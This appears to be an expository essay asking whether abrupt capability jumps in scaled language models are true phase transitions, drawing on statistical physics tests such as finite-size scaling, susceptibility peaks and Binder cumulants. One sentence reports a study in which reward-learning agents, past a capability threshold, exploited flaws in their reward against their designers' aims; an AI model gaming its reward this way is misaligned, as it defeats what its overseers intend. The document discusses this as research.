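# Whether capability jumps in scaled AI models are phase transitions in the physicist's sense

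## Phase transitions and jumps in capability: the basic ideas

In physics, a phase transition is a change of a material from one state to another, as when ice melts or a heated magnet loses its magnetism. Since about 2021, machine learning researchers have also used the term for a pattern in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. As developers build bigger models, scores on most tests rise gradually, but scores on a few stay near zero, or near the level of guessing, over a long range of sizes and then climb steeply. Physicists have an exact definition of a phase transition and ways to check for one, so it makes sense to ask whether these steep climbs qualify.

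The standard example is the addition of two three-digit numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested models of eight sizes on 2,000 random problems, giving each model fifty solved examples first. The smallest model, with 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), got 0.15% right. Accuracy was still only 0.75% at 2.7 billion parameters and 0.90% at 6.7 billion, but it rose to about 8% at 13 billion and about 80% at 175 billion. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described this pattern as a "hockey stick" in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. A search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 problems, so memorized answers explain very little of the largest model's score.

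There is no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores could have risen abruptly somewhere in that 13-fold gap or evenly across it. On two-digit addition the three largest models scored 12%, 56% and 100%, which looks far more gradual, but perhaps only because one of them happened to score near the middle of the range.

The threshold for addition is also not fixed. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters solve 98.5% to 100% of three-digit additions. Their problems involve no carrying, which makes them easier than OpenAI's, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between these scores and 0.90%.

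### How the phrase came in

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it, so, they argue, nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models. They also call the change a phase transition, meaning a "dramatic change in overall behavior" that examining smaller systems would not have revealed.

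They cite a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg for that sentence. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) describes this line of work, which consists of mathematical models and simulations of search algorithms and of networks through which activation spreads. Their behaviour diverges at particular values of the network's parameters. This is much closer to the physicist's meaning than the explanation by Wei and colleagues, which concerns what an observer could have foreseen.

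The term "phase transition" was already in use by then. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, compared GPT-3's arithmetic to melting ice. A few months later, in the blog post *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase and kept "phase transition" for the sharp cases. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, applied the term to agents that learn from rewards. Past some threshold of capability, an agent began to exploit flaws in its reward and did much worse at what its designers wanted.

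The definition given by Wei and colleagues does not mention a limit of infinite size, which is central to the physicist's definition of a phase transition, and any curve that starts near chance and ends well above it would satisfy their definition. *Emergence* (2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, is therefore too generous when it credits them with making the idea of a phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats their definition, along with the objection that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers.

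### Control parameter, order parameter, size

To describe a transition, a physicist first picks a control parameter, the quantity that the experimenter varies, such as temperature. The order parameter is the measured response, which is near zero in one phase and clearly nonzero in the other. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, gives magnetization as the order parameter of a magnet and density (strictly, the difference in density between liquid and gas) as that of a liquid turning to gas. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that in physics a huge number of interacting parts is a precondition for a transition, not the quantity being scaled. A block of iron, for example, becomes magnetic when it is cooled, not when atoms are added to it. On the GPT-3 curve, by contrast, the horizontal axis is the number of parts.

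Heated water can change in three ways, depending on the pressure. At ordinary pressure it boils at 100 °C, and its density drops at once by a factor of more than a thousand. Liquid and vapour coexist while it boils. This is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps and two phases can coexist. At higher pressures the jump is smaller, and at about 374 °C and 220 atmospheres it disappears. At this critical point the transition is continuous: the order parameter reaches zero without a jump, while its fluctuations grow without limit. At still higher pressures, heating turns a dense fluid into a thin one without any transition. Just above the critical pressure the density can fall very steeply but still smoothly, which physicists call a crossover.

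A magnet can show the same three kinds of change. Below its critical temperature, slowly reversing the surrounding magnetic field makes the magnetization jump to the opposite direction, which is a first-order transition. With no field, cooling the magnet through its critical temperature makes the magnetization grow continuously from zero, which is a continuous transition. If the field stays on during cooling, the magnetization rises smoothly, and the change is only a crossover.

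### Why no finite system has a sharp transition

Physicists define a phase transition by a singularity, a point at which some bulk quantity jumps, kinks or becomes infinite as the control parameter varies. Steepness alone does not make a change a phase transition, because a smooth crossover can be arbitrarily steep. Kadanoff writes that "no phase transition can ever occur in a finite system".

Each possible arrangement *c* of the system's parts has an energy H(c), and at temperature T (in units of energy) its probability is proportional to exp(−H(c)/T). The sum of these terms over all arrangements is the partition function, Z = Σ exp(−H(c)/T). The free energy is F = −T ln Z, and its slopes and curvatures give the bulk quantities that experimenters measure, such as magnetization. Every term in the sum is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and field. A finite sum of such terms is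 also positive and smooth, so its logarithm is smooth too. F can therefore have a jump or kink only if the sum is infinite.

A toy model of a magnet treats an atom as an arrow that points either up (+1) or down (−1) in a field of strength *h*, measured relative to temperature. The partition function is Z = exp(h) + exp(−h), and the arrow's average direction is tanh(h), an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1. The transition width is the range of *h* over which the curve goes from 10% to 90% of its rise, which is about 2.2.

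If N arrows have no effect on one another, the average direction is still tanh(h) and the width stays at 2.2 for any N. If they are locked together so that all must point the same way, Z becomes exp(Nh) + exp(−Nh), the average becomes tanh(Nh), and the width becomes 2.2/N, which is 0.0022 for a thousand arrows. The curve is smooth at every finite N and becomes a true step only in the limit of infinite N, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit. Real magnets below their critical temperature are more complicated, but Kadanoff describes the same pattern in numerical studies, where the change gets steeper with more sites until a casual observer would call it sudden.

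In the toy model, a thousand locked arrows produce the curve tanh(1000h), and so does a collection of independent arrows that are each a thousand times as strongly magnetic. Only the locked arrows have a transition in the limit of large N, so a steep curve at one size does not show that a system has a phase transition. The only way to tell the two systems apart is to change N and see whether the width of the curve's steep region changes.

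Boiling water is a finite system too, but a kettle holds more than 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding of its transition is far too small for any thermometer to detect. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) discusses a proposal that covers such cases, under which a finite system counts as having a transition if its infinite counterpart has a singularity. But the proposal does not fix where in the finite system the transition lies. Heat capacity and susceptibility (how strongly the order parameter responds or fluctuates) peak at different places, and both peaks move as N changes. A neural network is also finite, so on this reading even a genuine transition would have no exact threshold in any particular network.

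The same distinction arose early in neural network theory. Chover (1987), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, showed that certain infinite arrays of model neurons must have phase transitions. The finite versions may have none in the classical sense, but their short-lived behaviour can still change distinctly at critical values.

### Loss, seeds and the choice of axis

A capability curve plots a model's score on a task against the model's scale. The curve developers follow most closely is a different one, that of training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. For each token (a word or piece of one), the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the training loss is the average. This average falls very regularly as parameters, data and computing power grow together, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. On a plot with logarithmic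 axes, the points lie on a straight line. Wei and colleagues note that in some cases the line extends across more than seven orders of magnitude. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) traces the recent interest in phase transitions to abrupt gains like those seen with GPT-3, which appeared while the loss followed its smooth power law.

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while a specific ability improves abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues compare overall loss to seasonal averages and specific abilities to daily weather. Three-digit addition makes up a tiny share of all text, so a model's performance on it can change quickly without visibly affecting the average loss. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence against a transition in one ability. Even when an ability does improve abruptly, that is no evidence that the whole network has reorganized.

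Chance also affects a model's score. A training run starts from random parameter values and takes its data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. Runs with different seeds are independent repeats of one experiment. The GPT-3 curve has only one model at each size, so it doesn't show how far from 8% a second 13-billion-parameter model might have scored.

Jumps appear on plots with different horizontal axes, and the choice of axis matters for any comparison with physics. To show changes across model scale, Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, because compute and parameters rise together in most model families. There are exceptions, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher, which took similar compute although Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*,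 Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) take this kind of difficulty further. They argue that temperature is one number, whereas "scale" combines a large amount of text with an evolving set of parameters, and that it is unclear whether a model's abilities have distinct phases at all.

The best-known example of a jump across training time is grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which whole numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. The network answered the training half almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 steps. On the half it had never seen, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near 1,000,000.

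The delay is real, but the plot exaggerates it somewhat. The researchers left out weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero and helps such networks generalize, to show how late the change can come. The rise also took up to a tenfold increase in steps, which looks sudden on a logarithmic axis but would fill most of the plot on a linear one. Training time is also an odd candidate for a control parameter. A block of ice in a warm room melts over an hour or so, and a graph of that hour shows how heat flows into the ice, not the temperature at which ice melts.

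In the same experiments, the time the network took to generalize also depended on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of the table that the network could train on and measured the median time, over seven seeds, to reach 99% accuracy on the rest. When the share was around 25% to 30%, removing another 1% of the data lengthened that time by 40% to 50%. If researchers stop every run after the same number of steps, they will see a threshold in the amount of data, but longer runs would move it.

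### The question in exact form

Let w(N) be the transition width of a system of size N, which is the range of the control parameter between 10% and 90% of the rise. On a capability curve, it is the factor in scale between those two points. As N grows, w(N) may shrink to zero (or to one, if it is a factor), or it may level off at a larger value. We can't tell which from the GPT-3 curve, because each point has a different N and there is no second quantity to vary while N stays fixed. Nor can we tell from the grokking curve, because it comes from a network of one size.

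If the transition has a finite width, developers who test models at small enough steps in scale would see a weak version of a dangerous ability before the strong one. If the width shrinks toward zero, no fixed spacing of tests is sure to catch the ability while it is still weak, and a new model could have it in full when the last model tested had none of it.

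## How physicists tell a transition from a crossover

No finite system has a perfectly sharp transition, so physicists measure the same change in systems of several sizes. They vary the control parameter at each size and check whether the change sharpens with system size as fast as theory predicts. This method is called finite-size scaling. Its standard teaching example is the two-dimensional Ising magnet, because results can be checked against the exact solution Lars Onsager found in 1944.

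The magnet is a square grid with L sites on each side, or N = L² in total. Each site holds an arrow that points up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbouring arrows have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they point in opposite directions. The order parameter is the magnetization m, the average value of all the arrows, and the control parameter is the temperature T, in units of J. An infinite grid becomes magnetic below the critical temperature T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

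A computer can sample the arrangements of a finite grid by flipping arrows one at a time. It picks an arrow at random and calculates the energy ΔE that a flip would add. If ΔE is zero or negative, it flips the arrow. Otherwise, it flips the arrow with probability exp(−ΔE/T). N such attempts make one sweep, and after enough sweeps each arrangement appears in proportion to its probability. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* (2011), a set of lecture notes, works through most of the tests below on this magnet.

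### Order in larger and larger systems

The first check is whether the order persists as the system grows. A small magnet with no outside field occasionally flips from mostly up to mostly down, so m averages to zero at any temperature. Physicists therefore use ⟨m²⟩, where the angle brackets mean an average over many samples. As L increases, ⟨m²⟩ approaches a positive value below T_c. Above T_c it shrinks as 1/L², just as it would for independent arrows. Exactly at T_c it shrinks much more slowly, as L^(−1/4), so doubling L reduces it by only 16%. If ⟨m²⟩ shrank as 1/N at every temperature, the system would have no ordered phase and would fail this check.

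A magnet in a steady external field passes this check, because it stays magnetized at any size, but it has only a crossover. So physicists also measure how fast the change sharpens as the system grows.

The prediction depends on the correlation length ξ, which is roughly the width of the patches in which arrows agree. Near T_c, ξ grows as |t|^(−ν), where t = (T − T_c)/T_c is the relative distance from the critical temperature and the exponent ν is 1 for this magnet. While ξ is much smaller than L, the finite size of the grid has little effect. Once ξ reaches L, the patches cannot grow further and the change rounds off. Setting ξ equal to L gives |t| ∝ L^(−1/ν), so with ν = 1, doubling L halves the width of the rounded region.

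The same reasoning gives a formula for the whole curve, in which m now means the typical size of the magnetization regardless of direction:

m(t, L) = L^(−β/ν) F(t L^(1/ν))

Just below T_c, the magnetization of an infinite magnet grows as |t|^β, where β is 1/8 here. The same curve F applies to every size, so temperature and size matter only through the product t L^(1/ν), apart from an overall factor. Doubling the grid's width and halving its distance from T_c multiplies the magnetization by 2^(−1/8), or about 0.92.

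### The susceptibility peak

Fluctuations usually give a clearer signal than the order parameter. The susceptibility, χ = (N/T)(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²), is the variance of the magnetization times the number of arrows, divided by temperature. If the arrows fluctuate independently, the variance falls as 1/N and χ does not depend on size. If the whole system fluctuates as one block, the variance stays fixed and χ grows in proportion to N. A continuous transition falls between these extremes, because near T_c there are aligned patches of every width up to L.

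At a continuous transition, the peak of χ grows as L^(γ/ν), where γ is the exponent with which χ diverges in an infinite system. The Ising magnet has γ = 7/4, so doubling the side multiplies the peak by 2^1.75, or about 3.4. At a first-order transition in d dimensions, the peak grows as L^d and its width shrinks as L^(−d). At a crossover, the peak's height and width stop changing once the system is much larger than its correlation length.

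| Two-dimensional system | Continuous (Ising) | First-order | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak height when the side doubles | × 3.4 | × 4 | no change |
| Width when the side doubles | × 1/2 | × 1/4 | no change |
| Peak height from side 8 to side 256 | × 430 | × 1,024 | levels off |

As the number of arrows N grows, the width w(N) falls as 1/√N for the Ising magnet and as 1/N at a first-order transition. The width distinguishes these two kinds of transition better than the growth factors do, because 3.4 and 4 are close together. It is much easier to tell either kind from a crossover than to tell the two kinds apart.

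A first-order transition can still look continuous in small systems. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* describes a magnet with a first-order transition whose peak heat capacity should grow as L², where L is the length of the grid's side. Up to an L of about 64, the peak grew only as L^1.2, which looks like a continuous transition. It began to grow faster on larger grids.

A crossover can also be mistaken for a transition, because it keeps sharpening with size until the system outgrows its correlation length. Some chains of atoms are extreme cases. The standard one-dimensional magnets with short-range forces cannot have a transition above zero temperature, but *Finite size effects around pseudo-transition in one-dimensional models with nearest neighbor interaction* (2020) describes chains with an almost vertical step in one quantity and a giant peak in another, although nothing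 jumps or diverges. In the chains described in *Half-ice, half-fire-driven ultranarrow phase crossover in one-dimensional decorated q-state Potts ferrimagnets* (2025), adjusting the forces narrows the crossover exponentially without changing its temperature. The correlation length in such chains has a sharp but finite peak, according to *Spectral mechanism and nearly reducible transfer matrices for pseudotransitions in one-dimensional systems* (2025). An experimenter who only had chains shorter than the correlation length at its peak would see the change sharpen with each increase in length and could easily mistake it for a true transition.

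### Binder cumulants and data collapse

The susceptibility peak moves as the system grows, so it gives only a rough value of T_c. The Binder cumulant gives a more precise one. It is defined as U = (3/2)(1 − R/3), where R = ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩². Deep in the ordered phase, |m| is nearly constant, so R and U are both close to 1. In the disordered phase, m has a bell-shaped distribution around zero, for which R is 3 and U is 0.

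At T_c, ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩² scale as the same power of L, which cancels in their ratio. Large systems therefore all have nearly the same U at T_c, so their curves of U against temperature cross there. The curves get steeper as the system grows, approaching a step. In *A model project for reproducible papers* (2014), which uses grids with sides from 8 to 256, the susceptibility peaks at about T = 2.275. Extrapolating the crossings of the Binder curves gives T_c = 2.26934 ± 0.00006. That is only 0.00015 above the exact value, but the difference is more than twice the stated error.

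A crossover has no such fixed crossing point. *Three flavor QCD phase transition with Möbius domain wall fermions* (2025), a study of hot quark matter, computes the ratio R from deviations around the average. As the volume grows, R should tend to 1 at a first-order transition, to 1.604 at a continuous transition of the three-dimensional Ising type, and to 3 at a crossover. Some drift in the crossings is normal in small systems, and only a drift that never settles is evidence against a transition. *Critical Binder cumulant of two-dimensional Ising models* reports that the height at which the curves cross changes with the shape of the grid and the treatment of its edges, even when the type of transition stays the same, so the height alone does not reliably identify the type.

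Data collapse tests the whole scaling form at once. Physicists multiply each susceptibility curve by L^(−γ/ν) and plot it against t L^(1/ν). If the scaling form holds, the curves from all system sizes fall on top of one another. Usually T_c, ν and γ are unknown, so a program searches for the values that bring the curves closest together.

*Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* reports a fit to Ising grids with sides from 64 to 512 that gave T_c = 2.26921 ± 0.00002, ν = 0.9985 ± 0.0011 and γ = 1.750 ± 0.002, all very close to the exact values. The scatter was no larger than the measurement errors. When the fit also included grids of side 32, the scatter was about twice the expected size, and T_c was about three error bars too high. With three adjustable numbers and a narrow range of sizes, curves can look well aligned by eye even when the scaling form is wrong. The data fail the test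 if no choice of the three numbers removes the mismatch, even after the smallest systems are dropped.

### Marks of a first-order transition

Because two phases coexist at a first-order transition, a histogram of the order parameter over many samples has a peak for each. The valley between the peaks contains arrangements with both phases side by side. The boundary between them adds free energy in proportion to its area, which scales as L^(d−1) for a system of side L in d dimensions. The probability of these arrangements therefore falls as exp(−σL^(d−1)), where σ is proportional to the boundary's free energy per unit area. Two peaks at one size are only weak evidence of a first-order transition, and the stronger test is whether the valley deepens at this rate as L grows.

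*First-order phase transitions in the three-dimensional Blume-Capel ferromagnet* (Mataragkas, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) shows why physicists check how a histogram changes with system size. It reports simulations of a magnet whose spins can be up, down or zero, on cubic grids with side length L from 8 to 34. Well inside the first-order region, the valley between the histogram's two peaks deepened steadily with size. The peaks in susceptibility and heat capacity grew as L^3, with the fitted exponent matching theory to about 0.0001. At the estimated end of the first-order region, the histogram still had two peaks, but the valley hardly changed with size. The interface tension, the free energy per unit area of a boundary between phases, was 0.008 ± 0.020 there, which is indistinguishable from zero.

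Physicists have made this mistake. They argued for years about the kind of transition in an Ising magnet where the force between diagonal neighbours favours opposite directions. In a first-order transition, the Binder cumulant develops a negative dip that grows with system size. *Computational Studies of Quantum Spin Systems* treats such a dip as an unambiguous sign of a first-order transition, and in one of its two examples the diagonal force is 0.70 times as strong as the force between direct neighbours. Later that year, *Ashkin-Teller criticality and pseudo first-order behavior in a frustrated Ising model* (2011) put the end of the first-order region at 0.67 ± 0.01, so the transition at 0.70 is probably continuous. *Phase transitions in the frustrated Ising model on the square lattice* (2012) then found both two-peaked histograms and negative dips in a related model whose transitions are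 all certainly continuous. These errors were about the kind of transition, and nobody in this dispute mistook a crossover for a transition.

Hysteresis is another sign of a transition. *Non-equilibrium Characterization of Spinodal Points using Short Time Dynamics* (2008) describes how a system stays in its old phase after the control parameter has passed the transition, whether the parameter is rising or falling. The old phase is then metastable, meaning that it lasts for a limited but possibly very long time.

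A hysteresis loop alone proves little, because any slow system lags behind a control parameter that changes quickly. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, observed such a lag in a laser, whose light normally grows continuously from zero once the pump power passes a threshold. The light came on late when they raised the power quickly, but went out almost exactly at the threshold when they lowered it.

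The waiting time before a system changes phase is more informative. Pelissetto and Vicari (2017), in *Dynamic finite-size scaling at first-order transitions*, simulated the Ising magnet at 0.9 T_c, where reversing the field causes a first-order transition. They started each run with every arrow down and recorded when the magnetization switched. To flip, the magnet has to form a band of up arrows across the whole grid, and the boundaries of this band make the wait grow with the grid's side L roughly as L² exp(σL), with σ about 0.379. By that formula, the wait on a grid of side 40 is almost 8,000 times as long as on one of side 20. The flip takes very little time compared with the wait.

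The waits are also random, and Pelissetto and Vicari found that they follow an exponential distribution. About one run in ten flips within the first tenth of the average wait, and about one in twenty takes more than three times the average. Identical systems under identical conditions can therefore be in different phases at the same time.

This exponential growth holds only close to the transition point. In these simulations, the field became weaker as the grid grew. Further past the transition, small droplets of the new phase form and spread, and in a large system the wait no longer depends on size. Mean-field theory, in which each part responds only to the average of all the others, has no droplets. In that theory, the barrier grows with the whole volume, as *Spinodal-like scaling behavior after a temperature quench across the first-order phase transition* (2026) explains, and an infinite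 system can stay trapped forever.

### Critical slowing down

Near a continuous transition, a system takes longer and longer to recover from a disturbance, an effect called critical slowing down. In a simulation, the relaxation time τ is roughly the number of sweeps before an arrangement resembles an earlier one no more than chance would predict. It grows as ξ^z near the transition and as L^z at T_c, where z is another exponent. Hasenbusch (2019), in *The dynamic critical exponent z of the three-dimensional Ising universality class*, measured τ for the two-dimensional magnet at 27 sizes with sides from 8 to 120 and found z = 2.167 ± 0.002, so doubling the side makes relaxation about 4.5 times slower. At a crossover, τ would stop growing.

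That value of z applies to local updates, which change one arrow at a time, so a large patch can grow or shrink only at its edges. *New Monte Carlo algorithms for classical spin systems* instead flips whole clusters of aligned arrows and finds z = 0.25 ± 0.01. Doubling the side then lengthens the relaxation time by only about a fifth, although the magnet and its transition are the same. Weak slowing is therefore poor evidence against a continuous transition unless the experimenter knows how the system moves between arrangements.

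A first-order transition need not show critical slowing down. Each phase is stable, and its correlation length stays finite. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) points out that relaxation times and susceptibilities stay finite too. These finite values describe fluctuations within one phase, so they are consistent with the fourfold growth of the susceptibility peak, which comes from jumps between the phases. A system can wait a long time before it jumps and still recover quickly from every small disturbance until then.

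Slowing can appear past the transition, at the spinodal, where the old phase stops being even metastable. In mean-field theory the relaxation time diverges there, much as it does at a critical point. With short-range forces the old phase usually decays before the system reaches the spinodal, although its relaxation time rises on the way. *Critical Slowing Down at the Abrupt Mott Transition* (2023) reports an exception in a material that switches abruptly between conducting electricity and insulating. The material stays in its old phase so far past the transition that it gets close to the spinodal, where its relaxation slows.

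Marconi and colleagues measured this slowing in a laser by briefly changing the amount of light lost inside it. They repeated the change up to 100 times at each setting because individual responses varied a lot near the threshold. The average response lasted longest at the threshold. Earlier attempts had failed because they disturbed the pump power, which has no direct effect on the light while the laser is off. When the team raised the pump power steadily during the measurements, the slowest response came after the threshold, and faster increases delayed it further.

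### A case where the answer was "crossover"

Protons and neutrons consist of quarks held together by the strong force. At about two trillion degrees they break up into a plasma of quarks and gluons, the particles that carry this force. The early universe went through this change in reverse as it cooled, and for a long time physicists did not know whether it was a transition. A strong first-order transition would have formed bubbles of ordinary matter whose collisions could have produced gravitational waves.

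Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2006) settled the question with simulations in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*. The control parameter was temperature, and the system size was the volume of a box of quark matter. They measured the susceptibility to a small change in the mass of the lightest quarks.

Such simulations divide space and time into a grid, and the grid can affect the result. In a simpler theory with three light quarks, one version of the equations had produced a first-order transition for particles of realistic mass, while another version at the same grid spacing had produced a crossover. Aoki and colleagues therefore used the real quark masses, repeated the calculation at four grid spacings, and extrapolated to a spacing of zero.

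They did this for three volumes, 3³, 4³ and 5³ in units of 1/T_c³, boxes a few times as wide as a proton. They used four lattice spacings for each volume, which made twelve lattices, the largest with 48 sites along each side. The biggest box had almost five times the volume of the smallest, so at a first-order transition its peak should have been almost five times as high. At a continuous transition the peak would have grown somewhat less, but still substantially. On the coarsest grid, they compared volumes that differed by a factor of eight. The peak did not grow in any of these comparisons.

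They plotted the inverse of the peak height against the inverse of the volume. For a true transition, the line must reach zero at infinite volume, because the peak grows without limit. Their line reached 22 ± 2, which is eleven standard errors from zero. The probability of getting their data was about 10⁻¹⁹ if the transition was first-order and 7 × 10⁻¹³ if it was continuous. They concluded that the early universe went through a crossover.

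The sides of these boxes differed by a factor of only 5/3, a small range compared with the Ising studies, but this was enough because the alternatives predict such different growth. *Three flavor QCD phase transition with Möbius domain wall fermions* later applied the histogram test to the theory with three light quarks. At three volumes, the histogram had a single bell-shaped peak, which again indicates a crossover at the quark mass studied.

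### What the tests need

All of these tests compare systems of different sizes. Two sizes give a growth factor, but it takes at least three to see whether that factor is steady or still changing. The largest system should be much larger than the correlation length, which the experimenter may not know in advance.

Each size needs many independent samples, because susceptibilities, Binder cumulants and histograms all describe how the order parameter varies, which a single measurement can't show. For roughly bell-shaped data, a dozen independent samples at each of two sizes are enough to distinguish a 3.4-fold growth in variance from no growth at two standard errors. Distinguishing 3.4-fold from fourfold growth takes more than 500 at each size. Physicists usually have far more than that. Mataragkas and colleagues, for example, ran up to 57,344 copies of their magnet in parallel. Critical slowing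 down increases the computation needed, because successive arrangements in a single run stay similar for longer near the transition, where the measurements matter most.

Finally, the experimenter must be able to change the system's size without changing the control parameter. Suppose someone cooled an Ising magnet slightly each time they enlarged it. They would get one rising curve of magnetization, with a different temperature and size at every point. Both an Ising magnet with a true transition and a collection of independent magnets in a steady field could produce that curve.

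## What could play the part of size, control parameter and order parameter in a trained model

On GPT-3's addition curve, the number of parameters N is both the control parameter and the size of the system. A physicist's tests for a phase transition would require holding the control parameter fixed while the size goes to infinity, which is impossible when both are N.

*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) hypothesises that language models follow the same finite-size scaling formula as the Ising magnet, with N as the size and a separate variable in place of temperature. If that variable were N itself, the formula would reduce to an unspecified function of N, which could fit any curve. Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, report a transition as parameter count passes about 7 billion. Behaviour may well change near that size, but testing whether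 the change sharpens as models grow would require larger and larger models that all have 7 billion parameters, which is impossible.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* that a bigger model is not the same system made larger, because changing the width, depth or parameter count produces a different class of model. This is a fair objection to the models in *Latent Object Permanence*, which range from 1.5 to about 30 billion parameters but come from five model lines with different designs and training data. It is less convincing for a series in which every layer gets wider by a fixed recipe, because theorists routinely treat the width of such networks as a size and take it to infinity.

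Experimenters have several ways to separate the two roles:

| What the experimenter does | Size | Control parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Grows the data along with the model | Parameters | Training tokens per parameter |
| Enlarges the task and keeps the network | Modulus, answer length or vocabulary | For example, the share of examples used in training |
| Compares models at equal loss | Parameters | Training loss |
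| Changes the mix of training text | Parameters | Share of text on one subject |

It is also possible to give up on the infinite limit and measure only how wide the rise is.

### Growing the data with the model

The number of training tokens per parameter resembles the density of a gas, which stays the same when the volume and the number of molecules both double. In the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, the ratio of training examples to weights has a critical value. OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the ratio fell from 2,400 tokens per parameter in the smallest model to 1.7 in the largest.

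A fixed ratio is only useful if models that share it approach a common limit as they grow, and there is good evidence that their losses do. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescales the loss curves of models of different sizes so that training length and final loss, measured above an unavoidable minimum, both equal 1. The curves then fall on top of one another. For much of training, they differ by less than the curves from runs of a single model with different random seeds. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports the same collapse in a new family of models with a fixed ratio, but not in Meta's Llama-2 models, whose ratios differ.

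Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extended the method to a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters. They fitted the shared curve to five much smaller models and the first three of the large model's 95 checkpoints, and took the final loss from Microsoft's scaling law. Their forecast for the other 92 checkpoints was off by 0.34% on average.

This kind of collapse does not show a transition, because it compares different moments in training at one ratio and the shared curve is smooth. A finite-size test would need several ratios at each of several sizes, to check whether a score rises over a narrower range of ratios as N grows. With three sizes, ten ratios and 12 seeds for each combination, that is 360 training runs.

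The ratio at which an ability appears may also keep falling as N grows, without approaching any critical value, because larger models usually do better at the same ratio. The experimenter would then have to find some combination of ratio and size whose threshold value does not change with N.

### Enlarging the task

Bi and colleagues use the same small network throughout and treat the modulus of an arithmetic task as the size. Their control parameter is the share of the arithmetic table that the network trains on. Using only prime moduli keeps the tasks algebraically alike, and small networks take little enough compute to train many times. But they acknowledge that the task could exceed the network's fixed capacity at much larger moduli. The infinite-size limit would then describe a network too small for its task. This kind of experiment also doesn't show what happens when a developer scales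 up the model.

Answer length is another possible size, but it can produce sharpening too easily. Suppose a model gets each of *k* digits right with probability *q*, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is q^k. For three digits, this chance rises from 10% to 90% over half the range of *q*, but for thirty digits it does so over only 7% of the range. This looks like finite-size sharpening, although the digits have no effect on one another.

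The sharpening also disappears when model size N is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If the error rate per digit falls as cN^(−a), where *c* and *a* are constants, the score for a long answer of *k* digits is close to exp(−kcN^(−a)). This score rises from 10% to 90% as N grows by a factor of about 22^(1/a), whatever the value of *k*, so a longer answer moves the rise to larger models without making it narrower on this scale.

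A larger vocabulary lowers the chance of guessing correctly, so experimenters have to correct for guessing before they compare scores.

### Training loss as the control parameter

A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly can reach the same loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models of different sizes at the same loss. It reports that scores on some tasks stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold that does not depend on model size or the number of training tokens.

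If scores depend only on loss, the jump looks more like a crossover than a phase transition, because models of every size would follow the same curve of score against loss, and the curve would not get steeper as N grew. The formula in that paper has a kink at the threshold, but the scores are too noisy to tell a kink from a smooth bend. The comparison between sizes also covers only losses that the smallest models can reach.

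Loss is an outcome of training, which makes it an awkward control parameter. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) matches loss to energy, not temperature. The difference matters at a first-order transition such as melting. Ice melts at a single temperature, so the melted fraction jumps when plotted against temperature but rises steadily when plotted against the energy supplied as heat. A capability that improves gradually as loss falls could therefore still jump when plotted against some other variable.

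### The mix of training text

The share of training text on one subject is much easier to set. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts models trained on the mixture could recall. With 70 million parameters, recall stayed near zero until biographies made up 25% of the text and improved steadily only above 30%. With 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies, recall was near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% at 40%.

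Much longer training did not remove the threshold. At a share of 20%, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. The jump also appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it.

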